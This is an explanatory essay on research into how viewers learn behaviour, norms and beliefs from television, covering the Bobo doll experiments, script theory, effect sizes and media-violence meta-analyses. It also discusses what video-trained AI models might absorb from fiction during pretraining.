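# What an Agent Might Learn from Watching Fiction: Television Research and Video-Trained Models

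## What can be learned by watching, and how it is measured

People learn behaviour by watching others, on a screen as well as in person, which psychologists call observational learning. Since 1961, researchers have tested how far this extends to film and television, and whether viewers copy what they see, misjudge how common things are, or change their views of what is normal and right. The same question now applies to AI models trained on large collections of video, and to the agents built on them, such as robots, that act in the world. No known study has varied the share of fiction in a video model's training data and then measured how the model behaves. Claims about how fiction affects such agents are therefore inferred from findings about human viewers and from experiments on language models, which learn from text.

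### A scene from a crime drama

Two detectives knock on a door. The man inside flees through a window, one detective fires and misses, and the other tackles him in an alley and handcuffs him. At the station they question him for hours. One of them shoves him against a wall, and he gives up the address where an accomplice is holding a kidnapped girl. The captain grumbles about the paperwork and then buys the drinks. The detective who shoved him has missed his daughter's birthday, and nobody in the story thinks he chose wrongly.

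American television has had many such scenes. In *Normalizing Injustice* (2020), Color of Change counted the prime-time dramas on the four main networks in autumn 2019 and found that 21 of the 34 were about crime and law. Color of Change is a racial justice organisation that argues against the genre, but the count is simple enough.

The gunshot is relevant to a base rate, which is how often something happens in the real world as a share of all cases. The share depends on which cases one counts (arrests, shifts or whole careers), and the scene shows one shooting without the quiet days around it. For whole careers, *Research Says 27% of Officers Have Fired Their Guns on Duty* (Police Magazine, 2017) reports two Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 27% of officers said they had ever fired their service weapon on the job. In the other, 83% of American adults thought the typical officer had fired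 at least once outside training. Most adults were therefore wrong, but the surveys don't show why. Television and news coverage are both possible sources of the mistake.

The chase, the handcuffs and the interrogation form a script, a remembered sequence of actions in a kind of situation, which people can use to predict what others will do or to guide their own acts. The stock example is a meal in a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) describes a restaurant script with roles (customer, waiter), props (menu, bill), conditions for starting (hunger, money), an ordered series of scenes and a usual result. Bower, Black and Turner asked students to list the actions in familiar routines. The 33 who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of those actions were unique to a single student. In other experiments, people who had read a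 short story built on a script tended to remember actions that the script implied but the story had left out. People acquire scripts from direct experience or at second hand. Nearly everyone has eaten in a restaurant, but few people have made an arrest, so much of an arrest script is probably learned at second hand.

The shove conveys two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, here that detectives rough up suspects. An injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve of, and the captain's round of drinks hints that other police officers approve. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, stress the distinction because people often do what they approve of, which makes the two norms easy to confuse. Crime drama offers many examples of both. According to Colorlines' *STUDY*, a news summary of the Color of Change research,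 18 of 26 series showed "good guy" officials committing more wrongful acts than "bad guy" officials. A regular viewer might conclude that good police break rules all the time and still believe that the public condemns it.

The missed birthday concerns a value, which is something an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting across situations. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, uses this generality to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually refer to particular actions, objects or settings. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among friends. People also rank their values, and the ranking shows when two of them conflict, as duty and family do for the detective. But a single choice is weak evidence of what someone values, since the detective may care about the girl, promotion or obeying orders. Schwartz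 warns for the same reason against inferring someone's values from a few opinions. His survey asks people to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives.

### Learning, predicting, doing and approving

Someone who has watched a hundred of these interrogations may be able to act one out in detail, because she has learned the behaviour. She may expect the next detective she sees to shove a suspect, which is a prediction about somebody else. She may shove a person herself one day. She may also think that shoving suspects is right. None of the four guarantees any of the others, and a researcher who has measured one knows little about the rest. Much of the confusion over what television does to people, and over what video might do to machines, comes from conflating the four.

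Psychology has the longest history of studying the gap between learning and doing. *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001) divides observational learning into four processes. The watcher has to attend to the act, remember it in condensed form, be able to turn that memory into movement, and have a motive to do so. The motive can come from rewards the watcher expects, the watcher's own standards, or what happened to the person on the screen. When seeing another person rewarded or punished changes the watcher's behaviour, psychologists call it vicarious reinforcement. A watcher can learn an act and be able to perform it, but not do so for lack of a motive. In a 1965 experiment by Bandura, summarised in UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, children who had held back from copying an aggressive adult showed that they had learned the acts just as well once they had an incentive to perform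 them. A researcher who counts only spontaneous copying will miss that kind of learning.

What people do can also differ from what they approve of. Cialdini and his colleagues studied 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital garage, where each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. When the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on it, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. Americans widely condemn littering, and that disapproval was presumably the same in both conditions, but the littered floor gave drivers evidence that other people did it anyway.

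Every driver had also just passed one of the researchers' helpers, posing as a stranger. Half the time the helper dropped a handbill on the floor in front of the driver, and otherwise the helper just walked by. In the dirty garage, 54% of drivers who saw the helper litter did so themselves, compared with 32% of the other drivers. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. The drop from 14% to 6% is too small to trust by itself, but simple imitation would have produced an increase. The researchers' explanation is that the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, where drivers could see what most people did.

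Researchers measure children's approval of aggression by asking them about it. *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs* describes an item from a scale by the psychologists Huesmann and Guerra, in which children say how often a boy may hit a girl who has just insulted him, from never to always. Huesmann and Guerra call the answer a normative belief. The term can be confusing because it refers to the child's own standard, whereas an injunctive norm is a belief about other people's standards. A child can think hitting is fine while knowing that the adults around them disagree. On Huesmann and Guerra's account, as *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* describes it, the child's own standard can filter out aggressive scripts. A situation brings such a script to mind, and a child who disapproves rejects it before acting.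 If this is right, two children with the same script in memory can behave differently.

Prediction is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else. Bower and colleagues point out that people use the same scripts to plan their own actions and to understand what others are doing. A viewer who can predict a villain's every move has used the script only to understand the villain.

### Surveys, laboratories and the outside world

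The cheapest way to study an audience is to survey it and look for correlations. Researchers ask people how much television they watch, ask them separately what they believe, and check whether the answers are correlated. The belief questions do not mention television, as museum.tv's *Audience Research* explains, and respondents need not know where their ideas came from. A survey can cover thousands of people and years of ordinary viewing, which no laboratory can reproduce, but it cannot establish cause. A First Look, a site of teaching notes on communication theory, lists this as perhaps the hardest problem for research on television and fear. A person in a dangerous neighbourhood may be afraid and may also stay in and watch more television, with neither causing the other.

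Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can test whether viewing in one year predicts aggression in the next among children who started out equally aggressive. They can also run the test in reverse, to see whether aggression predicts later viewing. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* notes that results on the direction are still divided, with some studies finding influence only from media to behavior and another, on competitive games, finding it in both directions. Even when one clearly comes before the other, a third factor may be causing both.

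Laboratory experiments control for third factors by assigning people at random to one film or another. On average the groups then differ in nothing else, so any reliable difference afterwards comes from the film. But these experiments are less realistic than ordinary viewing. Most experiments on violent media measure short-term effects, and they can measure only behaviour that a laboratory can permit, which excludes most of what people worry about. An experiment can show that a film is able to change behaviour for an hour without showing whether a thousand hours of television did so at home.

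In a field experiment, the researcher still controls the conditions, but in an ordinary setting. In the garage study, for example, the researchers alternated clean and littered floors in two-hour blocks and watched drivers from a hidden spot. A natural experiment gives up that control and replaces random assignment with an outside event, such as the arrival of a television signal in some towns before others. It can detect effects on births, votes or crimes across whole populations over years. Its reliability depends on the event, though. If the signal reached richer towns first, wealth may explain the difference. A signal also brings a whole schedule, so even a sound result may not show which programmes mattered, or whether the time people took from other activities mattered more.

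### What r = 0.107 amounts to

All these designs can yield an effect size. Television research usually uses r, a correlation from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things move together. If r is 0, knowing how much someone watches doesn't help predict their belief with a straight line, and if r is 1, the prediction is perfect. In pooled research on television viewing and beliefs about the world, the average r is about 0.107.

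The traditional next step is to square it:

$$0.107^2 = 0.0114$$

or about 1.1% of the variance. Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean answer. So if researchers used viewing time to predict each person's answer, the squared errors would shrink by 1.1%, and 98.9% would remain. By the same arithmetic an r of 0.5 gives 25%, the illustration in *Effect Sizes*.

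Squaring makes a correlation of 0.107 look negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that squaring is actively misleading, using a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever land heads. The nickel's correlation with the payoff is 0.447 and the dime's is 0.894, which is double, as it should be for a coin worth twice as much. Squaring these figures gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much.

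They prefer a display that splits people into two equal groups and assumes that half of all the people have the outcome. The percentage with the outcome in the higher group is then 50 + 100r/2. For r = 0.107 this is 55.35, so about 55 of every 100 heavy viewers would hold the belief, against 45 of every 100 light viewers. For comparison, the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose has an r of 0.11, and the average published effect in social psychology is 0.21.

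Small effects can also add up. A baseball player's skill correlates at only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet over some 550 turns in a season it separates good teams from bad ones. Television viewing is repetitive too, but Funder and Ozer themselves caution that people get used to repeated stimuli and some effects level off. One also cannot simply multiply a correlation that already reflects years of viewing. It is also harder to be sure that a small effect is real. With 400 people in a study, an r of 0.10 is still not quite distinguishable from zero, and the smaller an effect is, the more easily a flaw in the study could have produced all of it.

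### How a video model learns from a clip

To train a video model, software turns a clip into numbers and hides, corrupts or withholds part of it. The model guesses what is missing. The software measures the error by comparing the guess with the original, then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process with the next clip.

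Designs differ mainly in the damage. V-JEPA, one of the systems in the survey *World Models (2026)*, has to fill in hidden regions of a video, and does so in a condensed description of the scene instead of pixel by pixel. Other models receive the present state of a scene and predict the next one. Most current video generators use diffusion, which Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, explain as follows. The software adds random noise to a clip in many small steps, and the model learns to work out what noise went in, so that it can take the noise away again. One common form of the error is

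$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the clip after $t$ steps of noise, $\epsilon$ is the noise that the software added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's guess at it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many clips and noise levels. A perfect guess scores zero.

In the crime drama, the software withholds the second after the detective raises his gun. If 60 of every 100 similar clips in the collection continue with a gunshot, a model that generates possible futures does best by producing a gunshot about 60 times in 100. The rate at which real officers fire affects this only through whatever real footage the collection contains.

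This kind of learning is passive in that the model takes no actions, meets no consequences and receives no reward for conduct. The error measures only the accuracy of the prediction, so correctly predicting a beating lowers it just as correctly predicting a rescue does. A child who sees a bully go to prison can imagine going there too, but for the model the prison is just more video to predict. Bandura observes that television shapes people's picture of the world most where they lack direct experience to correct it, and a model at this stage has no direct experience.

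Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. A video-pretrained model learns in this stage by predicting or reconstructing video. Post-training is later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves when people use it, and it can be much smaller. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video in pretraining. Fewer than 62 hours of robot video were then enough to turn it into a model that could plan movements for real robot arms.

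To act, an agent needs a policy, the part that turns what it observes into actions. *One from Infinity (2026)* describes two established ways of getting a policy from a video model. Engineers can leave the model as it is and search its predictions for an action with a good outcome, or they can train it further to produce actions along with future frames. GR-1, an example in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation (2026)*, took the second approach, learning to predict first-person human video before it learned robot actions. The two kinds of training can also happen together. In *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies (2026)*, a robot policy learns from action labels, which are records of the movements it should make, while the same network also learns to predict the coming video.

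## Aggression copied from the screen, from 1961 to the present dispute

Psychologists first tested whether children copy what they watch by studying aggression, starting with adults the children saw in person. In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 36 boys and 36 girls, aged three to nearly six, from the Stanford University nursery school. They matched the children on how aggressive they already were in the nursery, then randomly assigned 24 to watch an aggressive adult, 24 to watch a calm one and 24 to watch nobody.

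### The doll experiments

Each child sat in a corner making pictures with stickers and potato prints. In the opposite corner an adult had a construction set, a mallet and a Bobo doll, a five-foot inflatable figure that bounces back up when knocked over. The calm adult played with the construction set for ten minutes. The aggressive adult played with it for about one minute and then attacked the doll. This adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it and kicked it around the room, shouting words such as "Pow!"

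The experimenter then took the child to another building. To annoy them slightly, she let them start playing with some attractive toys and, after about two minutes, said she was saving those for other children. The child could play with anything in the next room, which held a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and dart guns, along with crayons, a tea set and toy animals. The adult model was no longer present. For the next 20 minutes, a judge behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behavior in 240 five-second intervals.

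All but two of the 24 children who had seen the attack performed some of its unusual acts. About 70% of the other children performed none. The average scores, taken across boys and girls, were:

| What the child did | Saw aggressive adult | Saw calm adult | Saw no adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the physical attacks | 12.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Copied the aggressive phrases | 8.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Punched the doll in an ordinary way | 13.4 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
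| Other aggressive acts and remarks | 20.7 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Aggressive play with the guns | 7.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

Bandura and his colleagues expected children to punch the doll anyway, so they gave the adults a routine that a child was unlikely to invent. The children who saw the attack copied that routine, and about a third of them also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella." Ordinary punching hardly differed between these children and those who had seen no adult. Their other aggression was reliably higher than that of children who had watched a calm adult, but not reliably higher than that of children who had watched nobody. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that children learn particular acts by watching, but much weaker evidence that watching makes them more aggressive in general.

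Some boys objected to the woman's attack ("Ladies are supposed to act like ladies"), while both boys and girls admired the man's. Boys who had watched the man copied his physical attacks far more than girls who had watched him, with average scores of 25.8 and 7.2. Each of these groups had only six children, so the finer comparisons between the sexes are shaky.

The 1961 experiment did not involve a screen. In *Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models* (1963), the same three researchers divided 96 nursery-school children into four equal groups. One group saw the attack live, another saw it on film and a third saw a "cartoon", in which a woman dressed as a black cat attacked the doll on what looked like a television. The fourth group saw no attack. Average total aggression was 83 for the live attack, 92 for the film and 99 for the cartoon, against 54 for the fourth group. The cat was the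 least realistic of the three models, but the children who watched it did not treat its behaviour as irrelevant to them. The totals include aggression that nobody had demonstrated, so they are better evidence of a general increase than the 1961 results, though the children were still tested only minutes after watching.

### Seeing someone punished

Bandura's 1965 experiment, *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses*, separated what children learn from what they do. He showed 33 boys and 33 girls a short film on a television set, in which a man attacked a Bobo doll in several unusual ways. The children were in three groups, whose versions of the film differed only in the ending. In the first version, a second adult praised the man and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In the second, the other adult called him a bully and spanked him with a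 rolled-up magazine, according to Texas Wesleyan University's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*. The third version had no second adult.

Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a doll and other toys while observers counted how many of the man's acts the child copied. Children who had seen him punished copied fewer than the others. Those who had seen him rewarded copied about as many as those who had seen nothing happen to him.

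The experimenter then offered every child stickers and juice for each of the man's acts they could show her. The gap between the groups disappeared, and the large gap between boys and girls nearly did too. Seeing the man punished had made children less willing to copy him, but it had not stopped them from learning how.

Vicarious reinforcement in this experiment, then, was mostly vicarious punishment, and children copied aggression that simply went unpunished. This matters for real programmes because the National Television Violence Study, which coded American television in the mid-1990s, found that perpetrators went unpunished in 73% of violent scenes. A small child may also fail to connect an arrest in the last five minutes with the villain's violence in the first ten.

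A related experiment shows that children can copy people they disapprove of. According to VioLit, a database of research on violence, 80 nursery-school children were assigned to different conditions. In two of these, they watched a five-minute television programme about a man who attacks another man in a playroom and either wins or is punished. Bandura, Ross and Ross reported in *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning* (1963) that children who saw the attacker win copied him more. Many said they would like to be him, and some of the same children called him mean, so his success apparently made his methods attractive even to children who thought them wrong.

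### Why a child may not copy

In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) explains that when a child doesn't copy a behavior, any of four processes may have failed: attention, memory, reproduction or motive.

Television holds children's attention more easily than most other teachers do, because children watch it without anyone making them. In one experiment, children watched a screen in a darkened room, and those who knew beforehand that they would get a reward for copying correctly learned no more than the rest. Bandura thought that people remember what they see as both images and words. Someone who has watched a person walk through a maze remembers the route better as a string of letters, such as RLRRL for right and left turns, than as a series of pictures. Mentally rehearsing an act also helps people remember it, so a viewer can practise something that nobody would let them do.

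A learner may be physically unable to reproduce an act. A small child may know how to drive and be able to make every movement, but be too short to reach the controls. The 1965 experiment varied motive. Earlier theorists had thought that a learner had to perform an act and be rewarded for it before learning it. UTEP notes that the children's performance when offered juice and stickers counts against this, because they had acquired the acts before anyone rewarded them.

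### Was it aggression?

The obvious objection is that a Bobo doll is made to be hit. Simply Psychology's *Bandura's Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning* lists this and other criticisms, including that children might have taken the adult's attack as a demonstration of how to play with the toy. Nobody got hurt, and a child who sits on a doll and punches its nose may not want to hurt anybody.

The scores for ordinary punching are evidence against part of the objection. If the doll alone explained the children's behavior, those who had seen no adult model should also have hit its head with the mallet, but they rarely did. However, a child trying to please the experimenter would also copy the unusual acts, because the adult had just made a point of demonstrating them. The 1965 result fits this account too. A child who sees an adult scold the man for his aggression can infer that the adults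 there do not want it. When one of them later offers juice for copying him, the child can infer that they now do. On this account, the children still learned socially, but they learned what the adults in the laboratory wanted.

Simply Psychology also cites Cumberbatch (1990) for the finding that children new to the doll were five times as likely to copy the attack as children who had played with one before. If so, some of the effect came from novelty. Another criticism on the page is that the observers knew which condition each child was in. But according to the 1961 paper, one man scored all 72 children and knew the condition only of those for whom he had been the model (24, given the design). A second observer independently scored half the sessions, and the two agreed closely. Still, a child who picks up the mallet and shouts "Sock him" reveals the condition, as Bandura and his colleagues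 admitted.

The experiments establish that preschool children can learn a new sequence of acts from a few minutes of film and perform it soon afterwards in a place where it seems allowed. I would not infer from them that the children had become dangerous. Researchers needed other evidence, and arguably another theory, to tell whether the children would do the same to another child, months later, with adults disapproving.

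### Scripts: stored, recalled and vetoed

The psychologist Rowell Huesmann supplied that theory in the 1980s. Observational learning explains how a viewer can acquire an act but, as *When severe violence becomes a script* points out, it doesn't explain why almost none of the millions who see the same violence repeat it. Huesmann proposed that people learn scripts, and that a script has to get through several stages before anyone acts on it.

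A boy has seen many films in which someone insults the hero and the hero hits him. He stores the sequence as a script, including the usual result, which is that the insults stop. He strengthens it by replaying it in his head or acting it out with friends. When another boy insults him in the playground, the similarity brings the script to mind. It comes more easily if he has seen it recently, often or vividly, or if he is already worked up. He then checks it against what he thinks is acceptable and what he wants to achieve. If he thinks hitting is wrong, or wants to keep his friends, he drops the script and looks for another. If he hits the other boy and the insults stop, he is more likely to use the script next time.

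According to *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, Huesmann and Guerra proposed that a child's own standards affect earlier steps as well as the final decision whether to reject a script. In their account, a child who approves of aggression is quicker to see hostility where there is none and more likely to think of an aggressive response. They found that approval of aggression among children in the fourth and fifth grades (aged roughly nine to eleven) predicted more aggression in the sixth.

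The theory predicts that violent media should affect young children most in the long run, because they are still building their stock of scripts. Short-term effects should be larger in adults, who already have a large stock that a violent film can bring to mind at once. Bushman and Huesmann (2006), in *Short-term and Long-term Effects of Violent Media on Aggression in Children and Adults*, pooled 431 studies and found this pattern. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, although studies of children and of adults also use different measures of aggression, which could explain some of the difference.

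Other predictions have held up less well. If violent media make people quick to see hostility, habitual viewers and players might misread facial expressions. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* compared interactive with non-interactive violence and found no such bias.

### Following children for years

The longest studies come from Huesmann and his colleagues. An early one began in 1960 in a rural county of New York State. In *Does Television Violence Cause Aggression?* (1972), Eron, Huesmann and colleagues reported that among 211 boys, a preference for violent programmes at eight correlated at 0.31 with aggression ten years later. They found no such relationship among girls. Among the boys, aggression at eight did not predict a preference for violent programmes at eighteen.

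Huesmann, Moise-Titus and colleagues (2003) studied a later generation in *Longitudinal Relations Between Children's Exposure to TV Violence and Their Aggressive and Violent Behavior in Young Adulthood*. In the late 1970s the team interviewed 557 children around Chicago, aged six to ten, about the violent programmes they watched. About 15 years later they traced 329 of the children, asked them and people who knew them about their aggression, and checked criminal records. Childhood viewing of violence correlated with adult aggression at 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. The relationship held after controlling for the children's initial aggression, their intellectual ability and their parents' social class. Childhood aggression was a much poorer predictor of adult viewing.

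In that study, children who thought violent programmes portrayed life realistically also tended to be more aggressive as adults, as did those who identified with aggressive characters of their own sex. Both findings fit script theory, because a viewer has more reason to keep a script that seems true to life or comes from a character like them.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not assign the children to their programmes. They controlled for many factors, but a child's temperament, or violence at home that no interviewer heard about, could still have led both to violent viewing and to adult aggression. They also lost about two-fifths of the children. Not all long-term studies agree. Milavsky, Kessler and colleagues (1982), in *Television and Aggression*, followed American schoolchildren over three years and found only small relationships, which they could not distinguish from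 zero. The television network NBC paid for that study, which is a possible source of bias but doesn't show that the results are wrong. *From exposure to identification*, a study of violent Malayalam-language films, reviews more recent work on adolescents, which suggests that aggression and violent viewing reinforce each other.

### Taking television away, and bringing it in

In *Effects of Reducing Children's Television and Video Game Use on Aggressive Behavior*, Robinson, Wilde and colleagues (2001) tested whether children would become less aggressive if they spent less time watching television and playing video games. Teachers at one school in San Jose, California, gave third- and fourth-graders an 18-lesson course over six months. The children tried to go ten days without television, videos or video games, then aimed for a budget of seven hours a week. A similar school carried on as usual.

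By the end, classmates' ratings of aggression had fallen by 2.4 percentage points relative to the other school. Observers in the playground recorded 0.10 fewer aggressive remarks per child per minute. Physical aggression in the playground, parents' reports and the children's sense of the world as mean and scary also improved, but by too little to rule out chance.

This is a rare randomised trial with ordinary children in ordinary schools. It included only two schools, so anything else that changed at one of them could have affected the result. The course also cut all kinds of screen time. Children who watched less violence also watched fewer comedies and advertisements, played fewer games and had more time for other things, and we cannot tell from the trial which of these changes mattered.

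In 1973, a Canadian town that researchers called Notel was about to receive television. Its position in a valley had blocked the signal until then. Joy, Kimball and Zabrack observed 45 young children across Notel and two comparison towns, before television arrived and again two years later. They reported in a chapter of Williams's *The Impact of Television* (1986) that the rate of physical aggression rose by about 160% in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns.

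The increase is striking, but it comes from a few children in one small town. Freedman stresses in *Media Violence and Its Effect on Aggression* (2002) that children in the other towns, which had had television for years, were no more aggressive than Notel's children before television came to Notel. They should have been if television had such a large lasting effect. The increase might have been a response to a sudden change in the town's life. Charlton, Gunter and Hannan report in *Broadcast Television Effects in a Remote Community* (2002) that they found no comparable increase in bad behaviour in the playgrounds of St Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic, when television arrived there in 1995.

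The best early comparison for crime comes from the years 1948 to 1952, when the American government stopped issuing new television licences and some cities therefore got television years before others. *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Del Rosario and colleagues, 1982) tested whether crime rose in each set of cities when television arrived, and found no consistent rise in violent crime, burglary or car theft. Larceny, meaning theft without force or break-in, did rise, first in the early cities and a few years later in the others. Television at the time showed a good deal of violence but little shoplifting, so imitation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggested that poorer viewers had become frustrated by seeing so many things they could not afford.

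Even if television does not increase violent crime immediately, it could affect children who grow up with it. Centerwall (1992) argued in *Television and Violence* that homicide should rise 10 to 15 years after television arrives, once those children are old enough. He pointed out that it had roughly doubled among white Americans and in Canada but not among white South Africans, who had no television until 1975. *Crime Is Not the Problem* (Zimring and Hawkins, 1997) added France, West Germany, Italy and Japan, which had also acquired television but had no similar rise in homicide. Countries differ in too many other ways for either comparison to show much, but Centerwall's is much weaker once these four countries are included.

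### Violent films and quieter weekends

Cinema offers better data because the audience for violent films varies sharply from one weekend to the next, depending on what studios happen to release. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared American cinema audiences from 1995 to 2004 with assaults reported to the police on the same days. For every extra million people watching violent films, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by even more between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films were over. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

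Violence falls during the evening because people watching a film are not out fighting at bars, and violent films attract the people most likely to fight, especially young men. The fall after midnight seems to happen because people who spent the evening at a film have usually drunk less.

This does not contradict the laboratory, because the two methods make different comparisons. Let $a_v$ be the assault rate in some group after a violent film, $a_n$ the rate after a non-violent one, and $s$ the rate when the group does whatever it would have done without the film. Then

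$$\text{laboratory effect} = a_v - a_n, \qquad \text{cinema effect} = a_v - s$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 3 in every 100,000 young men commit an assault after a violent film, 2 after a comedy and 10 after an evening's drinking. The violent film then causes one more assault per 100,000 men than the comedy and seven fewer than the drinking. Laboratory experiments don't measure the second difference because their participants can't choose to go drinking instead.

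Dahl and DellaVigna found no rebound in crime over the following three weeks. Their method cannot detect slower effects, such as a script that a child learns at eight and uses at twenty. Their findings do rule out the idea that violent films prompt large numbers of people to commit assaults the same night.

### Pooling the studies

By the 1990s researchers had enough studies to combine in meta-analyses, which average effect sizes across studies and give larger studies more weight. The average effects have shrunk over time, partly because the questions have changed.

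Paik and Comstock (1994), in *The Effects of Television Violence on Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 217 studies of television and film and found an average r of 0.31. Experiments produced larger effects than surveys did. Bushman and Huesmann (2006) also included video games, music and comics, and found an average r of 0.19 for aggressive behaviour.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and the most persistent critic of this research, thought such averages were too high for two reasons. First, journals prefer positive results, so studies that find no effect are more likely to go unpublished. Statisticians look for this publication bias by checking whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. Second, many studies use measures only loosely related to aggression. In *The Public Health Risks of Media Violence* (2009), Ferguson and Kilburn pooled 25 studies of various media and found an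 average effect of 0.14, which fell to 0.08 after they corrected for publication bias.

The largest recent meta-analyses concern video games, and they are not direct evidence about watching, because a player also chooses to attack, practises doing it and earns points when it works. Games therefore involve direct reinforcement as well as observation. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, an appendix to a US Federal Trade Commission report, noted that most older research had been about television. The game studies still show how better controls change an estimate. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression over Time*, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed young people. The effect was 0.11 after controlling for earlier aggression, and about 0.08 after adding other controls. In *Do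 Longitudinal Studies Support Long-Term Relationships between Aggressive Game Play and Youth Aggressive Behaviour?*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) estimated the effect at 0.06 and found smaller effects in the better studies.

| Meta-analysis | Media | Before correction or further controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paik and Comstock, 1994 | Television and film | 0.31 | not given |
| Bushman and Huesmann, 2006 | Mixed | 0.19 | not given |
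| Ferguson and Kilburn, 2009 | Mixed | 0.14 | 0.08 (publication bias) |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | Games (interactive) | 0.11 | 0.08 (further controls) |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | Games (interactive) | not given | 0.06 (controls) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the long-term game studies report standardised regression coefficients, which measure how closely two things move together once other things are held constant. Funder and Ozer recommend a two-group display that Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced in 1982. In that display, an r of 0.19 means that about 60 of every 100 heavy viewers would be above average in aggression, compared with 40 of every 100 light viewers. At 0.06, the figures would be 53 and 47. Much of the public dispute has been about where in this range the true effect lies.

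Publication bias seems to have affected experiments more than surveys. *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017) reanalysed an influential meta-analysis of violent games by Anderson and colleagues. It estimated that, after correction for this bias, the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small, while the correlations in surveys looked largely unbiased. This is awkward for both sides, because the surveys held up better but experiments are the studies that can establish cause.

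### The case for a real effect

Craig Anderson, Brad Bushman and Huesmann base their case on the agreement between different methods. Experiments, surveys and long-term studies each have a different weakness, so it would be a coincidence if they all erred in the same direction. *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review by Anderson and colleagues, cites a joint statement from 2000 in which six American medical and public-health organisations said the research pointed overwhelmingly to a causal link between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children.

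They also argue that a small effect matters when nearly every child is exposed. Bushman and Anderson (2001), in *Media Violence and the American Public*, compared the correlation between media violence and aggression with well-known medical correlations, and ranked it above the one between lead exposure and children's IQ. Critics have objected that correlations for rare diseases are low even when the cause is powerful, so such comparisons can make psychological effects look stronger than they are.

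The claim that media violence causes aggression is more modest than its opponents sometimes suggest. The Catholic Health Association's *Media violence effects on children adolescents and young adults* states that media violence is one causal risk factor for physical aggression, both immediately and years later, but that heavy exposure will not by itself turn a well-adjusted child into a mass killer. On this view, violent media are one risk factor among many, and serious violence requires several.

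### The case for little or none

Ferguson and others reply that several methods can share a flaw. One possible flaw is in how laboratories measure aggression. In a common test, participants set the volume and length of a noise blast for an opponent, who usually doesn't exist. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) showed in *Press CRTT to Measure Aggressive Behavior* that researchers had scored this test in many different ways, and that the choice of score could change the result. A researcher who tries several scores and reports only the one that shows an effect can find effects where there are none, possibly without realising it.

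Another possible explanation is a cause that the surveys leave out. In *A Multivariate Analysis of Youth Violence and Aggression*, Ferguson, San Miguel and Hartley (2009) studied 603 mostly Hispanic young people aged 10 to 14. Depression and delinquent friends predicted aggression, but violence on television and in games did not once the model included those factors. However, if violent media lead a child to choose delinquent friends, controlling for the friends hides part of the media's effect.

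Some researchers have tried to limit their own freedom in analysing data by publishing their methods before seeing it. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) did this in *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour*, a study of about 1,000 British teenagers. They used official ratings to measure each game's violence and carers' reports to measure the teenagers' aggression, so that one person's answers could not produce a correlation on their own. They found no correlation. This was again a study of games, and few studies of film and television have used similar methods.

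The sceptics' position is strongest on criminal violence. In their meta-analysis, *The Effects of Media Violence Exposure on Criminal Aggression*, Savage and Yancey (2008) concluded that nobody had established a link. The American Psychological Association, one of the six signatories in 2000, moved towards a similar distinction for video games in 2020, when it said that there was too little evidence to blame them for violent behaviour, but that they had a small, reliable association with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

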